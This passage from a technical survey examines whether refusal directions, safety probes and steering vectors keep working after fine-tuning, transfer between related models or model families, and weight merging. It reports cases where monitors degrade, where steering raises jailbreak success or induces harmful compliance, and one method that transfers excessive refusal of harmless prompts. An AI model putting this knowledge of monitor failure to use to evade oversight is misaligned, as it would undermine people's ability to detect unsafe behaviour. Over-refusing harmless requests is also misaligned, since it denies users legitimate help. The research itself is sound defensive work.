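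Transfer can fail even when the new model has the information. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS, while one trained on GPT-OSS scored 0.787. But when a probe for correct answers to MMLU questions was moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one, it scored 0.948, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. Transfer into the small model was near chance.

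To test model updates, Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's refusal-compliance test, using the same 450 XSTest prompts and the same six layers in the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples, half of them refusals of unsafe requests. The table gives the range of average AUC losses over those four updates.

| Probe | AUC lost, Qwen2.5 3B | AUC lost, Qwen2.5 7B |
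|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.048 to 0.081 |
| Anchored, six layers together | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.001 to 0.012 |
| Anchored, one layer | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Anchored, six layers, anchors recomputed | 0.032 to 0.065 | 0.002 to 0.015 |
| Anchored, one layer, anchors recomputed | 0.026 to 0.076 | 0.033 to 0.067 |

Anchored probes that combined six layers lost much less than ordinary probes. In the 7B model, anchored probes that used one layer lost more than ordinary ones, an average of 0.130 after one update compared with 0.081. This suggests that combining layers may account for much of the benefit. An ordinary probe trained on the same six layers together would test that, but the update experiment included only single-layer ordinary probes.

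In the main version, the anchors keep their activations from the original model, and only the new prompts go through the updated one. The alternative is to run the anchors through the updated model too. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activations, this would have removed the loss entirely, because rotating both the anchors and the prompts leaves every angle the same. Some loss remained, so fine-tuning did more than rotate the activations. Recomputing the anchors often helped the single-layer probes but made the six-layer probes worse after several updates. In the 3B model, it raised the loss after LoRA training on 512 examples from 0.036 to 0.065.

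Quantization alone did little harm to the 7B model, as in Duan's test. In the 3B model, ordinary probes lost 0.036 after four-bit quantization, mostly at one layer, so probes in a small model may need checking even after quantization alone.

Ordinary probes show larger losses after refusal training than Duan's results would suggest, since Duan's median loss for refusal-compliance was 0.005. Part of the gap comes from how the two papers summarize their results. Duan's median includes quantization and training unrelated to refusal, while Bakker and Louizos average over layers, so one badly affected layer can raise the average. Bakker and Louizos also tested a smaller Qwen model and used different training examples. An operator should not assume that this monitor will still work after fine-tuning.

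### Drift of the refusal direction

The refusal direction also moves during later training. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025; a different group from Du, Li and colleagues, who compared base models with assistants) tracked it while fine-tuning the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The training data were 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general instructions, with no harmful content added. After each stage, the researchers recomputed the direction from malicious and benign prompts and measured its cosine similarity to the original.

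The cosine fell steadily in all three models, with the sharpest drop in the first of ten passes through the data. In the Llama models, the drift was larger in deeper layers. In Qwen, it was largest in the middle layers but also considerable in the late ones. The models became much less safe over the same period. In Llama 2, the share of harmful requests and jailbreaks that succeeded rose from 6 to 61 percent.

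This seems to conflict with the stability of Duan's refusal-compliance monitor. Despite its name, that monitor's labels separate unsafe prompts from safe ones, so it does not predict whether the model will refuse. A fine-tuned model may still represent a request as unsafe and answer it anyway, so the monitor could work perfectly on a model that no longer refuses anything.

Du and colleagues, like Duan, compute their direction from the type of prompt, but they report how far it rotates, while Duan reports whether a fixed probe still ranks prompts correctly. A large rotation can reduce a probe's AUC very little, as it did in Tsatsos's distilled models.

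### Holding the direction in place

Du and colleagues tried to prevent the drift by adding a penalty during fine-tuning. Before training, they record how far each training example's activations extend along the refusal direction $r_\ell$ at every layer. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell,\, j} \left| r_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,j} - r_\ell \cdot h^{0}_{\ell,j} \right|$$

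averaged over examples, where $h_{\ell,j}$ is the current activation at layer $\ell$ and answer token $j$, and $h^0_{\ell,j}$ is the recorded one. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the constraint. The model can change freely at right angles to $r_\ell$.

With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty reduced drift and harmful answers without hurting the reasoning task. Values of 1 or 2 preserved safety better but hindered learning. Because most drift happens early, the researchers next applied the strong penalty only at the start, then switched to ordinary training. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples, because benign data alone covers only one side of the refusal direction. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over two sets of direct requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

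| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty early | Strong penalty early, plus safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. The safety examples accounted for only part of the reduction in successful attacks. In Llama 2, adding them without the penalty left 35.3 percent of attacks successful. When the training data also contained 100 examples of compliance with malicious requests, 46.4 percent of attacks succeeded with safety examples alone, and 15.2 percent succeeded with the early penalty as well.

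On Llama 3, a rival method called SWAT defended better than the penalty alone, reducing successful attacks to 31.4 percent. SWAT shifts early learning onto parts of the model that matter less for safety. These percentages count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of harmless phrases. This test is crude, but harmfulness ratings by GPT-4o showed similar improvements.

The cosine similarity with the original direction also stayed higher under the penalty, and the version that best preserved that direction was the safest. This is evidence that drift contributes to the loss of safety, but it is not conclusive, because a penalty on activations at every layer may also preserve other parts of the model's behaviour.

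The same method might protect a safety probe. If the probe's weights $w$ replaced $r_\ell$ in the penalty, training would directly discourage changes in the probe's score. Only developers who control the fine-tuning could use it, and it could fail on harmful prompts if the training data contained none.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The amount of drift also depends on the training method. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, comparing supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Both methods updated all the weights, unlike Duan's adapters.

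Supervised training and reinforcement learning both improved the models at the task, but supervised training changed their alignment scores more. Across 15 measures, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy, it moved scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning. The researchers classified 18 of 60 scores as shifted after supervised training and 3 of 60 after reinforcement learning. Scores improved about as often as they worsened.

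To look inside the models, Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless, and divided it by the distance before training:

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{before}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the two groups moved closer together. Supervised training lowered the ratio, especially for refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning mostly left it near 1.

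Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour. The correlation was 0.81 for refusal (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92) and ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 in absolute value for the other six concepts. Some correlations were negative, possibly because the measured direction represents the absence of a behaviour. An operator could therefore use the distance as a warning sign, but only after learning for each concept whether it rises or falls with the behaviour.

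A compromise is to penalize changes in the model's next-token probabilities, relative to the original model's, during supervised training. In two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average shift in alignment scores from 4.7 to 2.3 points. It also undid some of the improvements, since it limits good changes as well as bad ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

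A ratio of 0.87 would not by itself make a monitor fail. In the toy model, shrinking the separation from 3 to 2.61 standard deviations lowers the AUC from 0.983 to 0.968. But the ratio does not measure rotation, and Elcock and colleagues did not copy probes between models. Their results fit those of Tsatsos, who found that reinforcement learning alone left activations almost unchanged. Together, the results suggest that monitors should degrade less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. Duan's benchmark did not include reinforcement learning.

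### Training a model to have several refusal directions

A developer could also make refusal less dependent on any one direction. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) did this in up to ten rounds. In each round they searched for a direction that controlled refusal, projected out every direction found so far, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without them. A second training objective kept the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

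In Llama 3 8B, projecting out all ten directions together raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0 to 1 percent. When each round of training removed only the latest direction, projecting out all ten afterwards raised the rate to 97 percent. The full method also reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak to 1.6 percent across five models.

The experiment includes a small test of whether steering vectors still work after further training. Each vector came from the model as it was in one round, and Coalson and Hong later added each one to the final model while it answered harmless requests.

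| Model | Directions that cut compliance below 80% | Below 50% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 2 | 2 |

About half of the directions still caused some refusals, and two or three in each model stopped almost all compliance. Between seven and eight were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so more directions remained useful for detecting harmful prompts than for causing refusals. All of this training rewarded refusal and so favored keeping these directions, which fine-tuning on a customer's data might not do.

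## Steering a fine-tuned model with vectors from an aligned relative

A model can recognize a harmful request and answer it anyway. This happens when a company fine-tunes a base model for medicine without teaching it to refuse, or when further fine-tuning erodes a chat model's refusals. The resulting model may lack a good refusal vector of its own, but a relative may have one. That relative is the chat model built from the same base in the first case, and the chat model before further fine-tuning in the second. If the two models still represent concepts along the same directions in activation space, an operator can add the relative's vector to the fine-tuned model's activations.

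### How InferAligner works

In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) steered three fine-tuned models with a vector from a related model. They made the three by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B separately on finance, medicine and mathematics, with ordinary conversations mixed in. None of the three had safety training. The vector came from Llama 2 Chat, which descends from the same base model and had extensive safety training.

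The researchers ran 64 harmful instructions and 64 harmless questions through both the donor and the recipient, using the chat template. At each layer $\ell$ in each model, they took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token and scaled it to length 1. This gave two vectors per layer, $\theta_\ell$ from the donor and $s_\ell$ from the recipient.

The recipient's vector serves as a probe, which the researchers call a guidance gate:

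$$g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the recipient's activation at the end of the prompt. The offset $b_\ell$ is minus the average projection of all the examples onto $s_\ell$, which puts the boundary midway between the two groups' averages. In the toy model, this rule gives the same probe as before. The gate from the layer where it is most accurate can control the intervention at every layer.

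When the gate fires, the system adds the donor's vector at every token position in layers 12 to 23:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha\, g\, \theta_\ell$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 4 after trying values on about 40 of the harmful test prompts. When the gate stays off, the recipient runs unchanged. Only the steering vector has to come from the aligned relative, because the gate uses a direction from the recipient itself.

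### Results in specialized models and LLaVA

Wang and colleagues tested the models on the remaining harmful instructions from the set that supplied the 64 examples, plus 500 jailbreak prompts. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify each answer as harmful or not. Two of the baselines only add text to the prompt, either discouraging harmful content or instructing the model to put harmlessness before helpfulness. A third adds 100 safety examples to the fine-tuning data. The last starts the specialized fine-tuning from Llama 2 Chat instead of the base model.

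Each cell gives the percentages for the finance, medicine and mathematics models, in that order.

| Method | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Accuracy on the specialized task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.4 / 31.6 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 21.4 / 42.2 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 25.0 / 29.2 / 14.9 | 34.8 / 25.8 / 37.2 | 92.8 / 43.4 / 38.0 |
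| Harmlessness-first prompt | 21.3 / 11.0 / 7.5 | 25.8 / 13.6 / 4.2 | 92.4 / 43.8 / 39.3 |
| 100 safety examples | 0.7 / 0.0 / 0.2 | 13.4 / 0.6 / 14.0 | 92.9 / 40.1 / 36.7 |
| Fine-tuning from Llama 2 Chat | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.4 / 2.6 | 93.7 / 40.6 / 36.8 |
| InferAligner | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |

InferAligner eliminated harmful answers to direct requests and left task accuracy unchanged. Its advantage over fine-tuning from the chat model is small. That baseline was nearly as safe, and it lost about 2 points of accuracy in medicine and mathematics but gained slightly in finance. A developer who has not yet fine-tuned could start from the chat model instead. InferAligner is more useful to someone who already has a specialized model and does not want to retrain it.

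The method also worked in recipients built from Llama 2 13B, Qwen 7B and InternLM 7B, using vectors from each family's chat model. The researchers doubled the steering strength to 8 for InternLM because its chat model was less well aligned.

LLaVA-1.5 was a harder test because its developers had trained it on images as well as text. Its language model is Vicuna, another descendant of Llama 2. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 harmful requests that make sense only with the accompanying image. Both the 7B and 13B versions answered many of them. With vectors from Llama 2 Chat, LLaVA refused them all and explained what was wrong with each request. They conclude that further training does not easily change the concepts behind these vectors. But the test again depends on a gate, and although it shows that the vector still produces refusals, it does not show whether images shift the activations.

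A later comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B was less favourable to fixed vectors. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), applying a single refusal vector at layer 14 still let 36.6 percent of attacks succeed, and applying it at the last layer let 25.9 percent succeed. Recomputing the vector for each query lowered these rates to 13.1 and 8.3 percent. The earlier perfect score on 100 requests may therefore not carry over to other attacks, though the two results don't contradict each other because the tests used different prompts and steering methods.

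### The relative's vector against the recipient's own

Wang and colleagues also tried steering each recipient with its own vector, $s_\ell$. Adding this vector did not effectively reduce harmful answers. Subtracting it did, but the answers became vague or irrelevant, with safety ratings of about 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5. Adding Llama 2 Chat's vector produced clear refusals, and subtracting it produced more harmful answers.

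The recipient's vector separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well enough to run the gate, but adding it does not cause refusal, probably because without safety training the vector mostly represents the harmful topic. As suggested earlier, this may also explain why refusal vectors transfer more easily from a chat model to its base than the other way.

When the recipient descends from a safety-trained model, its own vector should be better, since fine-tuning rarely removes refusal altogether. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, still found the ancestor's vector more effective. Their method, SPECTRA, writes the refusal direction $r$ into the recipient's weights:

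$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W$$

Here $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and $\Pi$ projects onto the few output directions that are most active on harmful prompts. For an input $x$ with original output $h = Wx$, the new output is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^\top \Pi h)\, r$$

The edit therefore steers the model with a strength that depends on the input. If the output has no component along $r$ within the harmful subspace, the edit leaves it unchanged.

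To compare the vectors, the researchers left out $\Pi$ and edited one layer of a medical version of Llama 2 Chat. They attacked it with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes the model comply. The attack succeeded 31 percent of the time without the edit, 25 percent with the recipient's own vector and 4 percent with the ancestor's. The ancestor's vector worked best at the layer where the search had found the recipient's refusal direction. At the vector's original layer, the attack succeeded 20 percent of the time.

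This comparison covers only one model, and the two vectors differ in token position as well as source. The search took the ancestor's vector from the last token of the prompt and the recipient's from the fifth-last. Chhabra and colleagues found that the edit distinguished harmful from harmless prompts much better along the ancestor's vector at the last token, just before the answer begins. A recipient vector taken from the last token might have done better than the one they tested.

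Evidence on how well safety directions survive fine-tuning is mixed. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) found that activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct and its fine-tuned versions had almost identical distributions at the single attention head that worked best for its method. But Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along every direction they measured, and other researchers saw the refusal direction drift steadily during training. One well-chosen head may be more stable than the residual stream.

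### How much of the benefit comes from the gate

Suppose the gate fires on a share $p$ of harmful prompts. Let $q$ be the rate of harmful answers when it fires and $r_0$ the rate when it does not. The overall rate is

$$pq + (1-p)\,r_0$$

A system could skip steering and print a fixed refusal whenever the gate fires, which makes $q$ zero. With the same gate, no steering vector can do better on this measure. Wang and colleagues tried this simpler system and describe its effect as similar to that of steering.

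Most of InferAligner's main result could therefore come from the gate. A harmful-answer rate of 0 means that the gate caught every direct request that the model would otherwise have answered harmfully. The unchanged task accuracy suggests that the gate almost never activated on the finance, medicine and mathematics questions. The borrowed vector most clearly improves the quality of the refusals, since the model explains its reasons.

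The gate's test was easy because the direct requests came from the same set as its harmful examples, and the specialized tasks look nothing like those requests. The gate may also partly detect the form of a request, since its harmful examples are instructions and its harmless ones are mostly questions. Harmless instructions that sound dangerous would have been a better test, but Wang and colleagues did not report results on any.

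Chhabra and colleagues gave five fine-tuned models 1,000 harmless instructions and measured how much false refusals rose under several methods.

| Method | Average rise in false refusals |
|---|---|
| Adding a refusal vector to every prompt | 94.0 points |
| Conditional activation steering, which has its own gate | 61.9 points |
| SPECTRA | 0.2 points |

A refusal vector without a gate makes a model nearly useless, and adding a gate doesn't guarantee a low rate of false refusals. The comparison leaves out how many attacks each method stopped, so part of SPECTRA's advantage could come from weaker steering. Its protection also varied between models. It cut GCG's success rate from 66 to 1 percent in the finance version of Gemma 2 9B, but only from 62 to 47 percent in the finance version of Llama 2.

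### Borrowing from a different model family

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) introduces CREST, a method that doesn't require the models to share an ancestor. CREST moves safety directions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into specialized models from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. It replaces the shared coordinates with a map fitted by least squares on 100 prompts, half safe and half unsafe.

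To choose a layer, they measure the distance between the donor's average activations for safe and unsafe prompts and take the layer where it is largest. They then match layers by relative depth:

$$\ell_R = \left\lfloor \frac{\ell_D}{L_D}\, L_R \right\rfloor$$

where $L_D$ and $L_R$ are the numbers of layers in donor and recipient. Layer 24 of a 32-layer donor would match layer 21 of a 28-layer recipient.

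For each request, the recipient first generates a few tokens without steering (15 for the code and mathematics models). The system then scores these tokens using a detection vector built from the recipient's own activations. If the score passes a threshold, the system computes a safety direction for that request by taking the donor's activation on the request preceded by a safe instruction and subtracting the donor's activation on the recipient's opening tokens. It maps this direction into the recipient's activation space and adds it there for the next 50 tokens. The steering strength is half the maximum at the threshold and rises with the score.

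| Recipient | Measure | Before | With CREST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Insecure code (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Mathstral-7B | Safe responses (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Refusals of unsafe medical requests (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Steering changed accuracy on the specialized tasks by at most 0.01. Gan and colleagues describe the code result as a 22.2 percent improvement, a relative figure that amounts to about 14 fewer insecure answers out of 351. The medical model had almost no room to improve.

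With the gate set to a fixed, low threshold, the rate of insecure code fell further, to 0.10, but the model solved only 5 percent of ordinary programming problems, compared with about 23 percent without steering. The choice of donor made a modest difference. With Gemma 2 9B as donor, the mathematics model scored 0.91, just below its score without steering.

It is unclear how much the map contributes. A donor activation has 4,096 entries, so 100 pairs are far too few to determine a full matrix. The experiments with maps between model sizes used many more prompts or first reduced the number of dimensions. Partly because activation norms tend to grow with depth, the layer rule also favours late layers, where steering vectors often have less effect. Gan and colleagues attribute the gains to the alignment between the two models' representations, since three donor families gave similar results.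 But they did not test a random direction or one from the recipient itself, so the gains could have other causes.

Other methods transfer safety between model families through outputs instead of activations. AlignBeam, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), mixes a small aligned model's next-token probabilities into the recipient's for the first few tokens. This raised the average refusal rate of five recipients on one set of harmful requests from 38.1 to 91.5 percent. It also transferred the aligned model's excessive caution. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusals, rose from 5.6 to 40.0 percent.

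Mixing outputs can also interfere with when a model stops writing. When Gan and colleagues used an earlier method of this kind to guide Mathstral with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 79.0 to 27.7 percent. Most of the wrong answers contained the correct number, but the model kept writing and the scoring program picked out a later number.

### Vectors from the difference between two models

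All the vectors so far compare two kinds of prompt. One can also compare two models on the same prompts. With $h_B$ for a base model's activation at a given layer and $h_F$ for the fine-tuned model's, the activation-difference vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \big(h_F(x_i, t) - h_B(x_i, t)\big)$$

where prompt $x_i$ has $n_i$ tokens. Adding $v$ to the original model should reproduce part of what fine-tuning did, without changing any weights. An operator could use such a vector to move a skill or a style into a related model. But it includes every average change that fine-tuning made, wanted or not, whereas a contrast between prompts cancels whatever the two kinds of prompt share.

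In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built these vectors from models fine-tuned to write insecure code. They added the vectors to the original models at three times their natural size, then asked the steered models for help with harmful activities mostly unrelated to code. The table shows the percentage of answers to one set of requests that were both harmful and coherent.

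| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The vector transferred the harmful change better than the coding habit. In all six models, the harmful answers contained less stray code with the vector than after fine-tuning. Vectors built from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations had similar effects, while vectors from training on secure code did not.

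In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning slightly lowered the harmful-answer rate on these requests, so the enlarged vector had an effect that fine-tuning did not. That effect depended strongly on the vector's size. In one test on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 0.32 percent at the vector's natural size, 37.38 percent at 2.5 times that size and 0 at five times. Only 4 of the 313 answers at five times were coherent, so the zero rate does not mean that the model was safe again.

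Cao and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, but their main tests measure compliance with harmful requests, which could rise simply because the vector weakens refusal. Those tests don't establish whether the steered models also became malicious in ordinary conversation. Either effect would be serious for an operator moving a vector, and a test limited to programming would miss both.

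### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector can weaken refusal even if it was built to change an unrelated trait. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the jailbreaks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

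In five of the six models, the cosine between a trait's vector and the model's refusal direction predicted how steering with that vector affected attacks, explaining at least 85 percent of the variation under one type of jailbreak. It predicted almost nothing in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B. Vectors that pointed against refusal made attacks easier, while those that pointed with it made attacks harder but could also make the model refuse harmless requests.

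Projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector shrank the effect on attacks by only 15 to 25 percent in most of the models, which suggests that this overlap is not the whole cause. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may rebuild the removed component.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to project out of the steering vector. They search for a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful prompts, with the constraints that the steered trait should stay close to its original strength and refusals of harmless prompts should not increase. The table shows the average success rate over three traits and seven attack settings.

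| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors produced 105, 88 and 113 percent of the intended effect in these models, in the order of the table. Steering with them raised false refusals on XSTest by at most 3.2 points. The correction also worked against three kinds of attack that the search had not used.

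Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful component is largely separable from the useful one. That may be true, but subtracting a component is the same as adding a second vector in the opposite direction, and the search rewards extra refusal. In both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often than with no steering at all, so the correction probably steered the models towards refusal as well as removing damage.

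Both studies used each vector in the model it came from. A vector from a related model could have further side effects, because any rotation between the models adds an unwanted component. A correction learned in the donor model may also fail in the recipient, so an operator should learn the correction in the recipient.

### Checks for a transplanted vector

A fall in harmful answers is not enough to show that a transplant worked. The operator should run at least these comparisons, with the same gate and layers throughout:

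1. *A random vector of equal length.* Cao and colleagues cite evidence that random vectors can weaken refusal, and any strong push can turn answers into nonsense that a judge counts as harmless. The borrowed vector should do clearly better than several random ones.
2. *The recipient's own vector.* The operator should compute it at the same token as the donor's and tune both strengths separately. If the two work equally well, there is no need to borrow.
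3. *A fixed refusal whenever the gate fires.* This shows how much protection the gate provides without any steering.
4. *Over-refusal.* The test needs ordinary instructions and also harmless prompts that sound dangerous, since a gate may handle the first kind well and fail on the second.
5. *Task accuracy.* The operator should measure it with the gate active and read some of the answers. In AlignBeam's tests accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so this check would have missed the large rise in false refusals.

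## Merged models

Papers use "merging" both for folding a LoRA adapter into its own base, which hardly changes the activations, and for combining the weights of several fine-tuned siblings, which can change them a great deal. No one appears to have tested how combining siblings affects a copied probe or steering vector.

### Folding an adapter into its base

When an operator serves an adapter separately, each adapted layer computes two products and adds them. After folding, it computes one:

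$$Wx + B(Ax) = (W + BA)\,x$$

A model with a separate adapter differs only by rounding error from one with the adapter folded into its weights, so a probe should give nearly the same scores on both. Duan tested both versions as a control and found large drops in 43.33 percent of cases with the adapter separate and 43.19 percent with it folded. The median difference between matched cells was 0.0000, and the two sets of failing cells overlapped by 98 percent. The damage therefore comes from the fine-tuning, not from how the operator serves the model. A probe that passes its tests with the adapter attached should also pass after folding.

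### What averaging would do to a direction

Now suppose a developer averages the weights of two siblings. The simplest guess is that the merged model's activations are the average of its parents' activations, $h \approx \tfrac12(h_1 + h_2)$. The difference of means then averages too, so $v = \tfrac12(v_1 + v_2)$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ both have length 1 and their cosine is $r$, then

$$\lVert v \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}, \qquad \cos(v, v_1) = \frac{\tfrac12(1+r)}{\lVert v \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

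The merged direction lies halfway between the parents' directions and is shorter than either, unless the two are identical. If only one parent has the feature, the merged direction is the same as that parent's but half as long.

The next table applies this to the toy model, assuming the noise doesn't change. The model's class averages lie 1.5 standard deviations either side of the midpoint. In the last row, the copied probe comes from the parent that has the feature.

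| Parents' directions | Cosine of merged direction with parent's | Length | AUC, copied probe | AUC, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Cosine 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Perpendicular | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.856 | 0.933 |
| Only one parent has the feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.856 | 0.856 |

The copied probe does equally badly in the last two rows. Retraining it helps when the parents' directions differ, but not when one parent lacks the feature, because the signal is then weaker.

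Merging would reduce detection at the donor's threshold more than it would reduce the AUC. Suppose that in the parent without the feature, harmful and harmless prompts both average (1, 1), the same as the donor's harmless average. The merged model's harmful average is then (2.5, 1). The donor's probe scores that point at exactly zero, so the monitor would catch half of the harmful prompts instead of 93 percent.

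Two models fine-tuned from the same chat model probably resemble the first row, because both inherit the chat model's directions. The last row is closer to merging a chat model with a medical model that was trained from the base model and never learned to refuse.

For the general merging recipe, with an ancestor $\theta_0$ and coefficients $\lambda_i$, the same reasoning gives

$$v \approx v_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i - v_0)$$

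An operator who has a steering vector for the ancestor and each parent could merge the vectors with the same coefficients used to merge the weights. *First-Order Steering* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this. When the weight changes are small, adding several fine-tuned models' weight changes to the base has approximately the same effect as adding a steering vector for each. The changes in real merges may be too large for this approximation to hold.

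### Whether activations really average

The evidence for averaging comes mostly from image classifiers. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network briefly, copied it, and finished training the two copies separately. In nearly every layer, the averaged network's activations pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two copies' activations. The lengths of these two vectors could differ, so the result supports the prediction for angles but not for thresholds. The pattern also held for independently trained networks, but only after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's.

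In a follow-up, *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models fine-tuned from the same base on different tasks, which is closer to how developers merge language models. They found that the merged model's activations roughly matched the average of its parents' activations in both direction and length. The models tested included vision transformers and T5, an early language model, but no chat models. More pretraining made the match closer, while the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks hardly mattered. Their partial proof ties the error to the distance between the parents' weights, so lengthy post-training could weaken the match.

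Researchers tested whether later layers can use averaged activations. They took a pretrained vision transformer, replaced its activations at one layer with the average of two fine-tuned models' activations, and ran the remaining layers. The model performed both tasks well, whereas it performed only one well when given activations from a single fine-tuned model. This is encouraging for steering merged models, although the experiment did not test a steering vector.

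Another pattern is possible in very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes merged activations of the form

$$h^{(\ell)} \approx \lambda^{\ell}\, h_1^{(\ell)} + (1-\lambda)^{\ell}\, h_2^{(\ell)}$$

where $\ell$ is the layer. With a 60/40 merge, the first parent would have 58 times the second's weight by layer 10, so a feature found only in the second parent would almost disappear. This formula cannot describe close siblings, however. Merging a model with an exact copy of itself changes nothing, but the formula would shrink its activations at layer 10 by a factor of about 500 in an equal merge.

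Averaging also reduces the variance of activations. If a neuron has the same variance in both parents and its values correlate at $c$, the variance of the average is $(1+c)/2$ times the original. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi et al., 2022) found a typical correlation of about 0.4 between matched neurons in independently trained image networks, which implies a 30 percent loss of variance in one layer. The loss compounded with depth, and variance fell more than tenfold in the last layers of two image networks. Rescaling each neuron to its expected mean and variance restored much of the lost accuracy.

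Sibling models' activations should correlate much more strongly, since the models start from the same weights. At a correlation of 0.95, the loss in one layer would be only 2.5 percent. Lower noise would also help a probe somewhat. In the last row of the table above, a noise correlation of 0.4 would raise the AUC from 0.856 to about 0.90.

Merging many models changes each parent's features more than merging a few. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, merged eight vision transformers, each fine-tuned for a different image task. They compared the merged model's final-layer activations with those of each parent and found clear differences for every task and merging method. Average accuracy was 65.8 percent with plain averaging, 69.1 percent with task arithmetic, which adds the parents' weight changes to the base using one adjustable coefficient,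 and 80.1 percent with AdaMerging, which learns the coefficients from unlabelled data. The more accurate methods also produced activations closer to the parents'.

These differences are consistent with the averaging rule, because an average of eight models should differ from each of them. If only one of the eight has a feature, plain averaging shrinks it to an eighth of its length. In the toy model, this would lower the AUC of that parent's probe to 0.60.

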